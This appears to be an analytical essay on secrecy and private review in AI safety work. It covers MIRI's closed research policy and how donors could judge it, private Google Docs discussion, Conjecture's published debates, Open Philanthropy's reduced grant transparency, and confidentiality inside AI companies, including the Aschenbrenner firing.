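The policy covered technical research, but MIRI's strategy was public. In the announcement, MIRI said it thought AI built on present methods would be too opaque to align, hoped to find better foundations in time, and considered this a better use of its staff than persuading other researchers to take the danger seriously. Outsiders could dispute the first and last claims from general knowledge, but they couldn't judge whether MIRI was finding better foundations, because the results were private.

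The nature of the work made this worse. Soares wrote that, for the time being, people would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Outsiders who can't follow a company's engineering can at least try its product, but MIRI had no product and had decided not to share the abstract arguments.

MIRI still published some research, but outsiders couldn't judge the rest from it. Its favourite public results of 2020 included Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to describe an agent without fixing in advance where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis one has considered may be false. In the update that listed these results, MIRI warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

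### How donors judged work they could not read

Donors still had to decide whether to fund MIRI. Some relied on Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed AI safety organisations each year, comparing what each had produced with what it spent. *Slate Star Codex*, a widely read blog, recommended the review in *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019*. Before MIRI adopted the policy, Larks had described its work as a long-shot bet that its specific view of the strategic landscape was correct, and thought MIRI was basically irreplaceable if that view was right.

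This method needs output to compare. In the review for 2018, which appeared a month after the announcement, Larks found that MIRI had published essentially nothing that year, with a few exceptions, and called the situation very awkward. If donors refuse to fund secret work, they press researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. If they fund anyone who says that the work is important and has to be secret, charlatans will learn to say it. Larks listed some less flattering reasons why an organisation might publish nothing: it failed to produce anything publishable, it enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets, or it is doing something bad and doesn't want to be caught. Larks didn't accuse MIRI of any of these, and thanked its staff for spending time trying to explain their work, but a donor had no way to rule these explanations out.

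Larks considered several ways round the problem. Donors could trust researchers whose moral code they knew and understood, but Larks did not think that MIRI, or many other organisations, met that standard. Employees might expose wrongdoing without revealing the dangerous ideas. Or large donors could read the secret work and endorse the charity, so that small donors could rely on their judgment. Larks noted that if MIRI was doing this, it had not disclosed it.

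Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI, whose *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports $4.38 million from it that year, more than twice what all the other donors gave together. The size of a grant doesn't show what the funder read, though a small donor might have taken this one as a sign that someone well informed had seen MIRI's undisclosed work. A funder can reasonably back a group for its past work or its people.

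### What silence reveals

How much a donor should conclude from a research group publishing nothing depends on how likely that would be if the research were going well, compared with how likely it would be if the research were going badly. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this reasoning and are not estimates about MIRI.

Suppose a donor starts with a 30% belief that a project is going well. The group has no secrecy policy, so it would normally publish good results. Say that it would stay silent for a year with probability 0.2 if the work were going well and 0.9 if it were going badly. By Bayes' rule, after a silent year the donor should believe that the project is going well with probability

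(0.30 × 0.2) / (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 0.09.

Now suppose that the group has a policy like MIRI's. It would probably be silent either way, say with probability 0.9 if the work were going well and 1.0 if it were going badly. The calculation becomes

(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 1.0) = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 0.28.

Silence cuts the donor's confidence by more than two thirds in the first case and barely changes it in the second. If each further year of silence counted as fresh evidence, the donor's confidence after three silent years would fall to less than 1% without the policy, but only to about 24% with it. Successive years aren't independent, so both figures exaggerate the change, but the gap between them would remain large.

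The policy protects a successful group with good reason to be quiet from being unfairly judged a failure, but it protects a group that really is failing just as well.

Economists have studied the same problem in markets. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can either prove it to buyers or say nothing, but can't lie. If quality were spread evenly between 0 and 100 and every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume an average of 50, so sellers with anything better would prove it. Buyers would then assume that the remaining silent sellers averaged 25, and those above 25 would prove their quality too. This would continue until only the worst sellers had nothing to gain from proof, so buyers would be right to treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality. Larks' suspicion of an organisation that publishes nothing follows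 similar logic.

The result depends on buyers knowing that the seller has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when buyers aren't sure, sellers with bad information can withhold it. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the seller has no information about the product. Sellers who know that their quality is above about 33 still disclose it, but those below 33 keep quiet, and buyers value a silent seller's product at about 33. Buyers can't assume the worst because they can't tell which silent sellers are withholding bad information and which have none.

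A secrecy policy gives a similar innocent explanation for silence, and in one respect a stronger one. In Dye's model, sellers with the best news always announce it. Under its policy, MIRI might release a very powerful insight last, because it would be the most likely to help capabilities. Outsiders therefore couldn't assume that they would have heard about a major success, and the 0.9 in the calculation depends on that assumption. A donor might have believed that MIRI would release a success half the time, since its findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI. After a silent year, that donor should have lowered their estimate of the probability of a success from 30% to about 18%.

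The choice of policy is also evidence for donors. If failing groups are twice as likely as successful ones to adopt secrecy, the decision to adopt it should lower the donor's 30% to about 18%, even before any silence. In MIRI's case, the timing is evidence against this suspicion. MIRI adopted the rule about a year after introducing the new research directions, when its researchers were excited about them, and Soares wrote that none of them expected the work to die soon, though this too was MIRI's own account of what its researchers thought and felt.

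Donors had to rely on MIRI's progress reports. In December 2019, MIRI said that it was making steady progress and remained excited, but was disappointed with the concrete results so far. It was then trying to raise $1 million and expected to have a research team of 20 within a few months. A careful donor could have noticed the disappointment and asked about it, but could not have examined the results to judge whether "steady progress" was a fair description.

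### The announcement of failure

A year later MIRI gave up on the project. Soares wrote in the 2020 update that the closed research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main effort. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million that year, some of it on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Some researchers left, some kept trying to rescue the work, and others turned to different experiments.

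The project's failure does not prove that donors were wrong to fund it, since it was always unlikely to succeed. MIRI told the public that its main project had not succeeded, although its policy would have allowed it to say nothing or to go on reporting steady progress for years. It also held no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled. This conduct counts in favour of trusting its later reports.

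The policy looks worse when judged by its outcome. Its main promised benefit was speed, and Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly. The work might have been even slower in the open, and there is no way to make that comparison. But even if the policy sped up the work significantly, the gain wasn't enough.

Soares was also unsure whether the project had failed because of MIRI's execution, the inherent difficulty of the problem, or flaws in the underlying theory. The cause matters to others in the field because another team should try a good theory that MIRI executed badly, but not a flawed one. Outside researchers who had read the work might have helped to settle this, perhaps a year or two earlier, when MIRI could still have moved its staff to something better. Most of the research MIRI was running alongside the project was also closed, so outsiders could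 not tell whether it had the same weakness.

In the same update, MIRI said its disappointment had not made it any less pessimistic about other people's approaches to alignment. That conclusion may have been right, but the exchange had become lopsided. MIRI could read and criticise nearly everything other safety researchers published, while those researchers had only a few paragraphs to read about MIRI's central project.

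### What former staff described

The most detailed accounts from inside come from Jessica Taylor, who worked as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and left before it announced the policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) writes that research there became very secretive in her last year. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation that worked closely with MIRI.) She recalls that researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

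Soares remembered the origin of this differently. He said researchers themselves wanted closed projects, then argued endlessly about how much to conceal, even who was taking part, until he told them to get back to the research and come to him if they had trouble. Taylor was sure she had heard the rule announced at a meeting. In both accounts, colleagues inside MIRI sometimes didn't know what the others were doing, which makes it harder to regard internal review as a substitute for outside review.

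One commenter considered all of this normal, since people with government security clearances are often not allowed to discuss a project or admit that it exists, even within a small group. Taylor replied that the rule hid only who was on a secret project, and that nobody could work out a technical insight from that. Staff could have said "I'm working on something secret" and said no more. The comparison with classified work shows that people can live with such rules, but it doesn't rebut her point that this one protected almost nothing.

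She also reports pressure not to publish a blog post estimating when human-level AI would be developed, on the grounds that discussing it openly would bring the technology sooner. Such a forecast is strategy work and does not explain how to build anything. If she remembers correctly, the caution had by then spread from research results to the assumptions behind MIRI's plans. She disagreed with those assumptions, particularly the belief that such AI was probably coming soon, so the pressure would have kept readers from comparing her estimate with the leadership's.

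In a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she argued that the secrecy had become impossible to check even in principle. By her account, MIRI asked employees and donors for a great deal on the strength of extraordinary claims about its importance. It withheld the information they could have used to judge those claims, on the grounds that it was dangerous, and also withheld what they could have used to judge the danger. She called the result a "black hole" at the centre of the organisation. She added that people at MIRI encouraged her to think very carefully about the harm publication might do, but not about its benefits or the harm of concealment.

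Both essays cover much besides secrecy, and people disputed parts of them. Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood in several conversations he recognised. Another commenter said that after so many corrections he would assume any paraphrase of hers probably missed what the speaker had meant. Taylor accepted some corrections and edited her text. These disputes are a reason to be careful with her reports of who said what.

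The black-hole argument doesn't rely on anyone's memory of a conversation. It is slightly overstated, because the 2018 announcement publicly explained at length why MIRI feared publication. But that explanation depended on whether MIRI's ideas were more like interval arithmetic or more like probability theory, and readers couldn't judge that without seeing the ideas.

Thomas Kwa's account in the written dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) comes closest to measuring the harm done by the lost feedback. Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022 and worked on a later project, in a small team of mostly junior researchers who tried to understand how very capable AI systems might pursue goals. Soares mentored them for about four hours a day, one week in six. Team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but they needed Soares's approval to share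 his ideas outside the group.

In practice the two kinds of idea were hard to separate. The project was meant to help members absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any insight owed something to him. Before sharing one, a member would have had to work out where each part came from, and Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his own detailed models from the team because they were close to capability insights. As Kwa understood it, the caution was based on a theory that Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset useful for both safety and capabilities, and that this mindset could spread from safety researchers to OpenAI. He thinks they had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

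After about a year, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who had worked at MIRI. He pointed out so many problems with their research and their plan for making an impact that Kwa says he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to remain. Shlegeris could raise this without knowing any dangerous details, and it was about the strategic question of whether the project was worth doing at all.

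The case is a single recollection, and besides secrecy Kwa mentions the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. He thinks they would have done no better without Soares, since the point was to learn from him. An earlier warning also might not have convinced Kwa before he had spent months getting stuck. Even so, it is a rare case in which someone can name the criticism, the critic and the decision it would have changed.

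Kwa suggested the opposite default. He thought such a team was unlikely to produce a dangerous breakthrough suddenly, so it could work in public until it began to get impressive results, then go private. Working in public would bring in criticism early, when a project most needs it. Soares would presumably answer that an early insight can look harmless and turn out years later to have mattered, though how often that happens is an empirical question. Kwa's team produced no impressive research in a year, and he became less worried about sharing most of its work.

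### What MIRI releases now

Some of the strategic thinking from the closed years came out later. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* sets out what a project to build human-level AI would need to be run adequately. He wrote it in November 2017, and it appeared years later with light editing and reminders throughout that it dated from 2017. Readers can still learn from it and compare its expectations with what happened, but it appeared too late for them to help improve the plans MIRI was making when he wrote it. Outsiders know about the failed research itself mainly from short descriptions by the people who worked on it.

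MIRI made much more of its work public after the change described in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. Its recent output includes reports from a technical governance team and a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics have reviewed the book at length, sometimes harshly, and MIRI staff have answered them, an exchange that was not possible for MIRI's research from 2017 to 2020.

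In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a donor asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. The donor suggested that, for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could give the hours worked, the general type of project, whether it was still running and any effects it had had. These details would have given outsiders some sense of how much secret work MIRI did and what became of it, without revealing the ideas behind it.

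Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that people overestimated the role of secrecy. MIRI had adopted closed research years before for fear of speeding up AI, but he said it didn't publish complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try many odd things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one exhaustively. It was asking for money only from donors who were content with that, and he thought others should give it less. This is an honest policy for a charity, and donors can accept or reject it. It also means that fear of infohazards explained less of what outsiders couldn't see than the donor had supposed.

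When pressed for examples, Sabien called the book and MIRI's older theoretical research slam dunks. He considered the big research push that failed, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet", though it resulted in essentially nothing. MIRI's own updates date the closed directions to 2017–2020, so either he misremembered or he meant a later phase, and an outsider can't easily tell which. He may well be right about the bet, since a good bet can still fail, but a donor would need to know what the idea was and how promising it looked at the time to agree with him.

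Sabien also wrote that MIRI's staff seem to be pretty well calibrated when they estimate a project's chance of success. If so, about one in five of the projects they gave a 20% chance should have succeeded. A donor could check that from a list of old estimates and outcomes, with the projects identified only by number, but Sabien didn't provide one.

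## Private drafts and invitation-only discussion

Outsiders knew that MIRI was withholding research, but they seldom know when a private draft exists, and they don't see the comments on it.

Suppose a university researcher disagrees with Anthropic's public case for staying at the frontier and writes an essay arguing that a negotiated slowdown would do better. She shares a draft in Google Docs with eight colleagues, who leave sixty comments. Many correct the wording, and a few persuade her to rewrite a section. One colleague objects that no government could verify a slowdown. She disagrees, replies in the margin and marks the comment as resolved, which hides it. Another suggests a different route to an agreement, which she leaves out because the essay is already too long. Six months later she may publish the essay and thank all eight colleagues, but readers won't see the objection about verification.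 Or she may change jobs and forget about the essay, in which case readers won't see either one.

### What Wei Dai noticed

In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* (2019), Wei Dai asked other LessWrong users why people seemed to prefer discussing drafts in private, which he thought was wasteful. Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety for years, had noticed that the safety drafts people invited him to read often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for safety research. Some of the comments came from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of the ideas in the comments never reached the final document, because the author disagreed with them or wanted to keep it short.

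The tenfold figure is one reader's impression, and it includes comments about typos. People may also circulate the drafts they most want to discuss, which would make the comparison with an average public post unfair. But several people who answered Dai recognised the pattern and explained why they took part in it.

Some people preferred to discuss drafts in Google Docs because it shows each comment beside the sentence it is about and lets the author revise the text while the discussion continues. Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, thought it was much better for this purpose than any blog or forum. Others preferred the privacy. Lukas Gloor wrote that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to comment. In a private document, he could sketch how an AI might behave, because readers who knew him well would not mistake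 the sketch for a confident forecast. People who worked for organisations also worried about going on the record with a passing thought.

### The case for choosing one's readers

A pseudonymous commenter, Thrasymachus, gave the fullest defence of the practice. He said he usually knew who could improve his work, and that broadcasting a draft would almost certainly lower the average quality of the feedback. Sending someone a draft also carries an implicit promise to take their criticism seriously, whereas careful critics of a public post have no such promise and risk being ignored. He also preferred to make his mistakes in private, because the internet keeps a permanent record and people sometimes treat an offhand remark as evidence of the speaker's serious faults.

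Thrasymachus thought this arrangement served readers too. A small group removes the obvious errors before many people see them, and the author then puts their reputation behind the published version. Public critics can spend their time on the best form of the argument. On this view, private review prepares a document for outside scrutiny rather than replacing it.

Candour also matters to institutions with far more formal procedures. As chair of the US Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan told a congressional committee that the Fed's policy meetings could not work well if participants feared that their "half-thought-through" ideas would soon become public. He expected the record to become bland. Greenspan was defending his own institution's secrecy, but people with less to protect gave much the same account in their answers to Dai.

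Private conversation can also be faster. In another LessWrong discussion, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, described moving a public disagreement with a fellow researcher to private messages. He estimated that they understood each other about five times faster than they would have through long comments. He credited this mostly to the quick replies, and less to privacy and the short message format. He didn't have to justify claims the other researcher already accepted. He published a summary afterwards.

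Raemon pointed to a use of private documents that matters especially for strategy. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had long encouraged people to write their plans in Google Docs. The writer first shows a plan to one or two people as a basic check, and later to perhaps four people with different perspectives, who look for assumptions the writer missed. This is a sensible way to test a plan, but the process ends when people agree to carry it out, and nobody needs to write a public version. Thrasymachus's division of labour assumes that the work ends in publication, but a plan may never be published.

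### What everyone else loses

Authors choose critics they expect to be useful, and they may not expect much from someone who rejects their starting point. Thrasymachus acknowledged that a chosen group can become an echo chamber, but argued that publication would then expose the objections it had neglected. This can't help with a draft that is never published.

Public forums have a similar problem. Shah said that most of LessWrong's safety audience shared assumptions he didn't hold, and that this discouraged him from taking part. He had written a series of posts partly to introduce those readers to his own view, but the chapter that set it out received fewer votes than most of the material before it. For someone in his position, a well-chosen private group could offer more disagreement than a public post. But the author would still choose its members, and nobody outside the group could tell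 whether the author had chosen well.

Thrasymachus considered the exclusion of newcomers a bigger problem than lost comments. He hoped that established researchers would notice outsiders who made good public remarks and invite them to later drafts. Dai replied that this made private commenting stressful for him. If he said something foolish, the author might not invite him again, and he would miss arguments that might not appear in public for years, if ever. He had seen a couple of important drafts, still unpublished, only because he learned of them by accident and asked for access. Shah had felt the same anxiety, but not strongly or often.

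Raemon said Dai's reply significantly updated his view. He had thought people felt safer in private documents, but now suspected this was truer of authors than of commenters. A commenter who depends on the author for the next invitation has much more reason to soften a fundamental objection than a stranger on a public forum does.

Even people who worked on strategy could be outside these circles. A commenter on Rozendal and colleagues' 2019 essay on strategy research mentioned hearing of a fair amount of private work at OpenAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. The commenter judged from the essay's acknowledgements that Rozendal's group was not part of it. One of the group agreed, and said he hoped to find out how much explicit strategy research was happening in private and how much was just people talking. The commenter favoured a separate public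 discussion, since people who work in different settings tend to develop different blind spots.

The public also doesn't see the objections raised in private. Thrasymachus suggested that private commenters could rewrite their best points for the public. Raemon answered that in practice they don't, and that occasional reminders wouldn't change their incentives. Dai told Shah that when two people don't publish their conversation, nobody else can spot an error that both of them are making. A summary by one of them is unlikely to reveal it either.

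Some of this loss has nothing to do with secrecy. In *Pre-BoF documents and mailing lists* (2019), engineers who develop internet standards discussed where people should comment on early documents. One participant remarked that GitHub, a site for sharing code, doesn't make comments "vanish" once somebody has resolved them. Another complained that people who followed the official mailing list would not know about a related discussion in GitHub or "some random Google Doc". In *The problem with Google Docs*, one of the product's creators argues that good information about AI is so hard to find partly because conversations are separated from documents. Better software could fix part of this. Raemon wanted a button that would publish a finished draft with all its comments, but the commenters would then lose the privacy that had made them willing to write.

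### An assumption in the governance drafts

Later in 2019 Dai asked on LessWrong where people were discussing global coordination on AI safety. A source told him that much of the discussion was private. It often took a long time to become a book or paper, and some of it stayed private because people feared infohazards and the unilateralist's curse. Dai then got access to a sample of the documents, which he described as small but probably somewhat representative.

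What he read worried him. The writers all seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in safety research would produce AI that was both safe and able to compete with systems built with less care. On that assumption, the main task for governments and companies was to stop anyone from gaining a lead by spending too little on safety. Technical safety researchers, however, were still debating whether any feasible investment would be enough. If it wouldn't, the world would at some point have to stop, limit or slow the development or use of more capable AI.

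The two views lead to different policies. Suppose all developers comply with a treaty that requires them to spend a fifth of their budgets on safety. That might solve most of the problem if the drafts were right, but if the pessimists were right, any of the developers could still build something it couldn't control. A reader could improve every detail of the treaty without noticing that it depended on a disputed technical premise.

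One commenter said Dai's observation matched their own impression of governance researchers who weren't closely involved in technical work, with Bostrom as an exception. Other replies suggested the writers might have had reasons for the assumption. One person advised Dai to first convince technical researchers at places such as OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, then ask them to tell their governance colleagues. That advice implies many technical researchers were not yet pessimists, so the governance writers may have been following the experts they knew. Another commenter put the chance of extreme global cooperation at only about 5%. He was happy for a good share of governance researchers to work on less drastic measures, which were more likely to happen and would build credibility.

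Dai suspected that pessimists were hard to hear for other reasons. He knew of at least one person who had left a safety organisation partly because they thought the problem was too difficult. Another had told him privately that they had little idea how their research would contribute to safe, competitive AI, but as far as he knew had never written this publicly. The person he was answering had a very different impression. The two dropped their public discussion of the subject because neither could settle it without discussing particular people.

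Dai's sample can't show that private circulation caused the assumption, since governance researchers might have made the same one in published papers, and nobody else could check how he had read the documents. But the case shows that a group of informed people can share a premise that specialists in a neighbouring field dispute, and that one reader from that field may notice it quickly. An outsider can sometimes make such a premise public while disclosing little else. Dai described it in a few sentences without naming a writer or quoting a draft, and a commenter thanked him for sharing the useful part and revealing so little of the rest.

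He disliked losing comments to private documents, but he proposed a private forum where researchers could speak more frankly about how hard the problem might be. He thought they would voice some doubts only in private.

Writers now also argue publicly about coordination, so anyone who disagrees can reply. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), for example, questions the common belief that people can't coordinate to avoid building more dangerous AI.

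### Conjecture's recorded debates

A group can discuss a topic privately and still allow public review by publishing the transcript later. MIRI did this in 2021. According to the introduction reproduced in *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, the published series began with conversations between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo on Discord, a chat service, and included other people's replies from Google Docs.

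Conjecture tried to repeat this in late 2022 with staff from the AI companies. Miotti (2023), in *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, gave three reasons for making the arguments public. People who state their beliefs openly find it harder to shift position unnoticed, readers point out mistakes, and later arguments can build on earlier ones. Conjecture invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, as well as two funders and some independent researchers. Participants would debate in pairs, in writing, for about two hours on a private Slack channel, with a moderator if possible. The default topic was how hard alignment is. Afterwards, participants could clarify their positions, remove anything they considered an infohazard or a risk to their reputation, or veto publication.

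Four discussions took place, and Conjecture released two. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* records the first, between Christiano and Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour on 11 December 2022. The second, also in December, was between Shah, who by then worked at DeepMind, and Conjecture's Connor Leahy. Jimenez (2023) published the summary and transcript the following May in *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. The third was with an OpenAI researcher, and Conjecture decided not to release it after OpenAI strongly recommended that its employee not publish. The fourth was with John Wentworth, an independent researcher. According to the retrospective, it would appear shortly, but the project's index, *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (2023), lists only the debates with Christiano and Shah.

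In the retrospective, Miotti mainly blamed employers, writing that most of the people Conjecture contacted were very interested, but that many came back saying their organisations wouldn't let them share their positions publicly. But in the comments, Shah explained that his transcript was waiting for Conjecture to clean it up and that he hadn't yet sent it to DeepMind for review. He thought it mostly inaccurate to say that DeepMind discouraged him from discussing AI risk. Miotti then admitted to having overgeneralised, and clarified that the people from MIRI and the two funders had not been interested at the time, while those from Anthropic had said that their company was very strict about public communications and wary of risks to its reputation.

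That leaves Anthropic and OpenAI as the clear cases of employers standing in the way, and Miotti did not report OpenAI's reason. A commenter with no inside knowledge guessed that nervous lawyers or personnel staff were more likely responsible than fear of leaking capability insights. The terms give the guess some support, because a participant could have cut a dangerous passage and released the rest. Cuts would protect an employer's reputation less well, since the embarrassing part may be the employee's honest estimate of the danger. Miotti also thought Conjecture lacked the standing to attract enough participants, and encouraged someone of higher status to try.

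In the Shah transcript, Leahy put the chance that AI gets out of control and causes extinction or something similar at 90%, while Shah thought it less likely than not. Discussing one of his hopeful scenarios, Shah estimated that an AI system would need at least a year to go from behaving incoherently to being coherent enough to end the world. People in this scenario would already have built tools for supervising AI and would use that year to correct the problems they saw. Leahy expected less than a year, and objected that Shah was leaving the hard part, building those tools, to the future. With this record, a critic can dispute the year, the tools or Leahy's objection separately, and can hold both men to what they said.

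### Why a large funder publishes less

Open Philanthropy was at first unusually committed to explaining its grants in public. According to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, it generally published an in-depth account of most grants until September 2016, and when it didn't, it linked to a page explaining why.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, announced the end of that default in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016). He contrasted Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public and therefore needs to show nearly all of its reasoning. Open Philanthropy wanted to make riskier grants whose justification might depend on expert judgement and long private conversations. His main example was AI. Two blog posts explaining why AI risk deserved funding had taken more than 70 hours of his time, plus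 the time of many other people, and still gave only a broad outline.

Karnofsky also wrote that publication had brought the funder few helpful reactions from a general audience, because it couldn't make its full case to them, and that it relied instead on the communities that knew most about each subject. Relying on those communities is a reasonable way to save time, but the lack of helpful reactions is weak evidence about what outsiders could contribute, because readers who had seen only an outline could hardly find a mistake in the conversations behind it. The experts who had seen more were often people the funder already trusted, and in a small field some of them would have been hoping for its grants.

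Karnofsky gave other reasons that would apply even if writing took no time. Opponents could use details of a policy grant to anticipate what the recipients would do, and some might harass the funder's staff. Because of its work on AI risk, some people could see the organisation as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others could see it as obsessed with technology. Those impressions might make experts less willing to give it feedback.

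A change in procedure had also made openness more work. Programme officers, who choose the grants, had previously written one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it publicly. Under the new system they wrote only the internal version, and other staff prepared anything for the public. This gave the officers more time for their main work, but outsiders now read an explanation written for them and could no longer assume that it was the argument behind the funder's decision.

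Open Philanthropy still planned to publish annual reviews, a grants database and detailed accounts of selected grants, and Karnofsky believed it remained more open than any other funder that he knew of. Other foundations openly defend keeping some information private. The MacArthur Foundation promises timely information about its grants on its *Information Sharing* page, but also seeks to preserve "zones of confidentiality for planning and deliberations".

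Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has not returned to its early practice. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) recalls that the funder once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and even wrote about the possible downsides of new hires. This "radical transparency didn't scale well" as the organisation grew, which was one reason the old name no longer fitted. Openness remains one of its stated values. On the new website, each fund presents its own featured grants, whereas the funds previously shared a central database. To challenge the funder's AI strategy, a critic would need to know what it expected the featured grants to achieve and which alternatives it turned down, as well as which grants it chose to feature.

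## Confidential planning inside AI companies

Unlike a funder, which can choose how much to publish about its grants, an AI company employee usually can't choose how much to publish of the documents written at work, even her own. Suppose the employee who wrote the frontier memo begins to doubt it and wants an outside economist to check whether rivals really copy careful companies. Several rules limit what she can show him.

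### What an employee can show an outside critic

When she joined, she almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, promising not to disclose non-public information she learns at work. These agreements usually apply whether or not the information is valuable or dangerous, and they continue after an employee leaves. She can't send the economist the memo, quote from it or tell him what the leadership decided. She may be able to argue from public facts that rivals don't copy careful companies, but she can't reveal that her employer's plan depends on them doing so.

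Trade secret law also applies to people who have signed nothing. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Business plans can qualify. The training method in the memo almost certainly would, and the estimates of rivals' progress might. The general argument for staying at the frontier would be harder to defend as a secret, since Anthropic has published versions of it. The economist could be liable if he knew she had no right to share a secret with him, so a careful critic might refuse to open the file.

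A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticise the company. Employers often ask for one when somebody leaves, in return for severance pay. It restricts opinions as well as documents, so a former employee could break it with an accurate essay that reveals nothing confidential.

Under publication review, staff need approval for papers, blog posts and talks. If an employee rewrote the argument of a confidential memo as a general essay and removed every company secret, she would still have to submit it. Reviewers could remove parts of it, delay it or reject it, and outsiders would probably never hear about a rejection.

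Companies can also restrict access internally, so that most employees never see a document. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used a practice called "information tenting". Staff working on the project that became its o1 model had to check that a colleague was inside the same "tent" before discussing the work in shared offices. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who could criticise a plan.

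### The companies' reasons

Competitors read what AI companies publish. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in an open paper. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design, and ChatGPT became a serious threat to Google's search business. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety.

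Sharing plans with outside reviewers also creates a security risk. A foreign intelligence service that wants a company's methods may find it easier to approach a reviewer than to break into the company's own systems. Each extra copy of a plan increases the chance of theft, and plans often mention technical facts that their writers take for granted.

Companies also need to plan candidly. Greenspan's worry about the Federal Reserve's meetings applies to a company deciding whether to delay a model. An engineer who thinks the model is unsafe should be able to say so bluntly, without worrying about how it would sound in a lawsuit. This is a good reason to keep early discussion and individual remarks private, but a weaker reason to withhold the grounds for a decision after the company has acted on it.

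In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" but would make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. By that reasoning, the training method in the frontier memo should become more secret over time, while the memo's policy argument should become more public. Several disputes since then have concerned the kind of material that the Charter said would become more important to share.

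### Aschenbrenner and the planning document

In April 2024 The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. It was unclear what either man was alleged to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June. The previous year, he had written a brainstorming document about the preparations, safety work and security that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. According to NDTV, he said he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, and that this was "the leak." Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claims that he had removed sensitive information first and that such sharing was normal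 at OpenAI at the time.

By his account, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable when it announced its goal of solving alignment in four years.

Aschenbrenner believed the real reason for his firing was a different document, an internal memo he had written arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or key methods. Colleagues and some of the leadership mostly told him the memo was helpful. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members and received a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him months later, it told him the memo was why he was being fired instead of warned again. He also said a company lawyer had asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and whether he thought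 the government should be involved in AGI.

OpenAI didn't respond to Transformer. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. The two accounts conflict on why he left. OpenAI holds the records that could settle the question, and the public has seen neither document.

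Even so, the case shows how risky it can be to ask for outside criticism. Aschenbrenner shared a draft for comment, as many authors do, and thought he had removed anything sensitive. If he is right about the disputed line, the company treated a planning date as confidential although it had published something close to it. If he is wrong and the document did contain a real secret, a well-informed employee missed it while trying to remove such material. In either case, a cautious colleague would conclude that it is safer not to ask anyone for comments.

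The date soon stopped being sensitive. Two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published a long manifesto on the future of AI, which argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. According to Fortune (2025), it went viral, and he later turned it into a hedge fund's investment thesis. Anyone could now dispute his reasoning, and many did. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2024 OpenAI had also published its policy on how employees can raise concerns, though such a policy protects reports of wrongdoing better than requests for comments on a draft.

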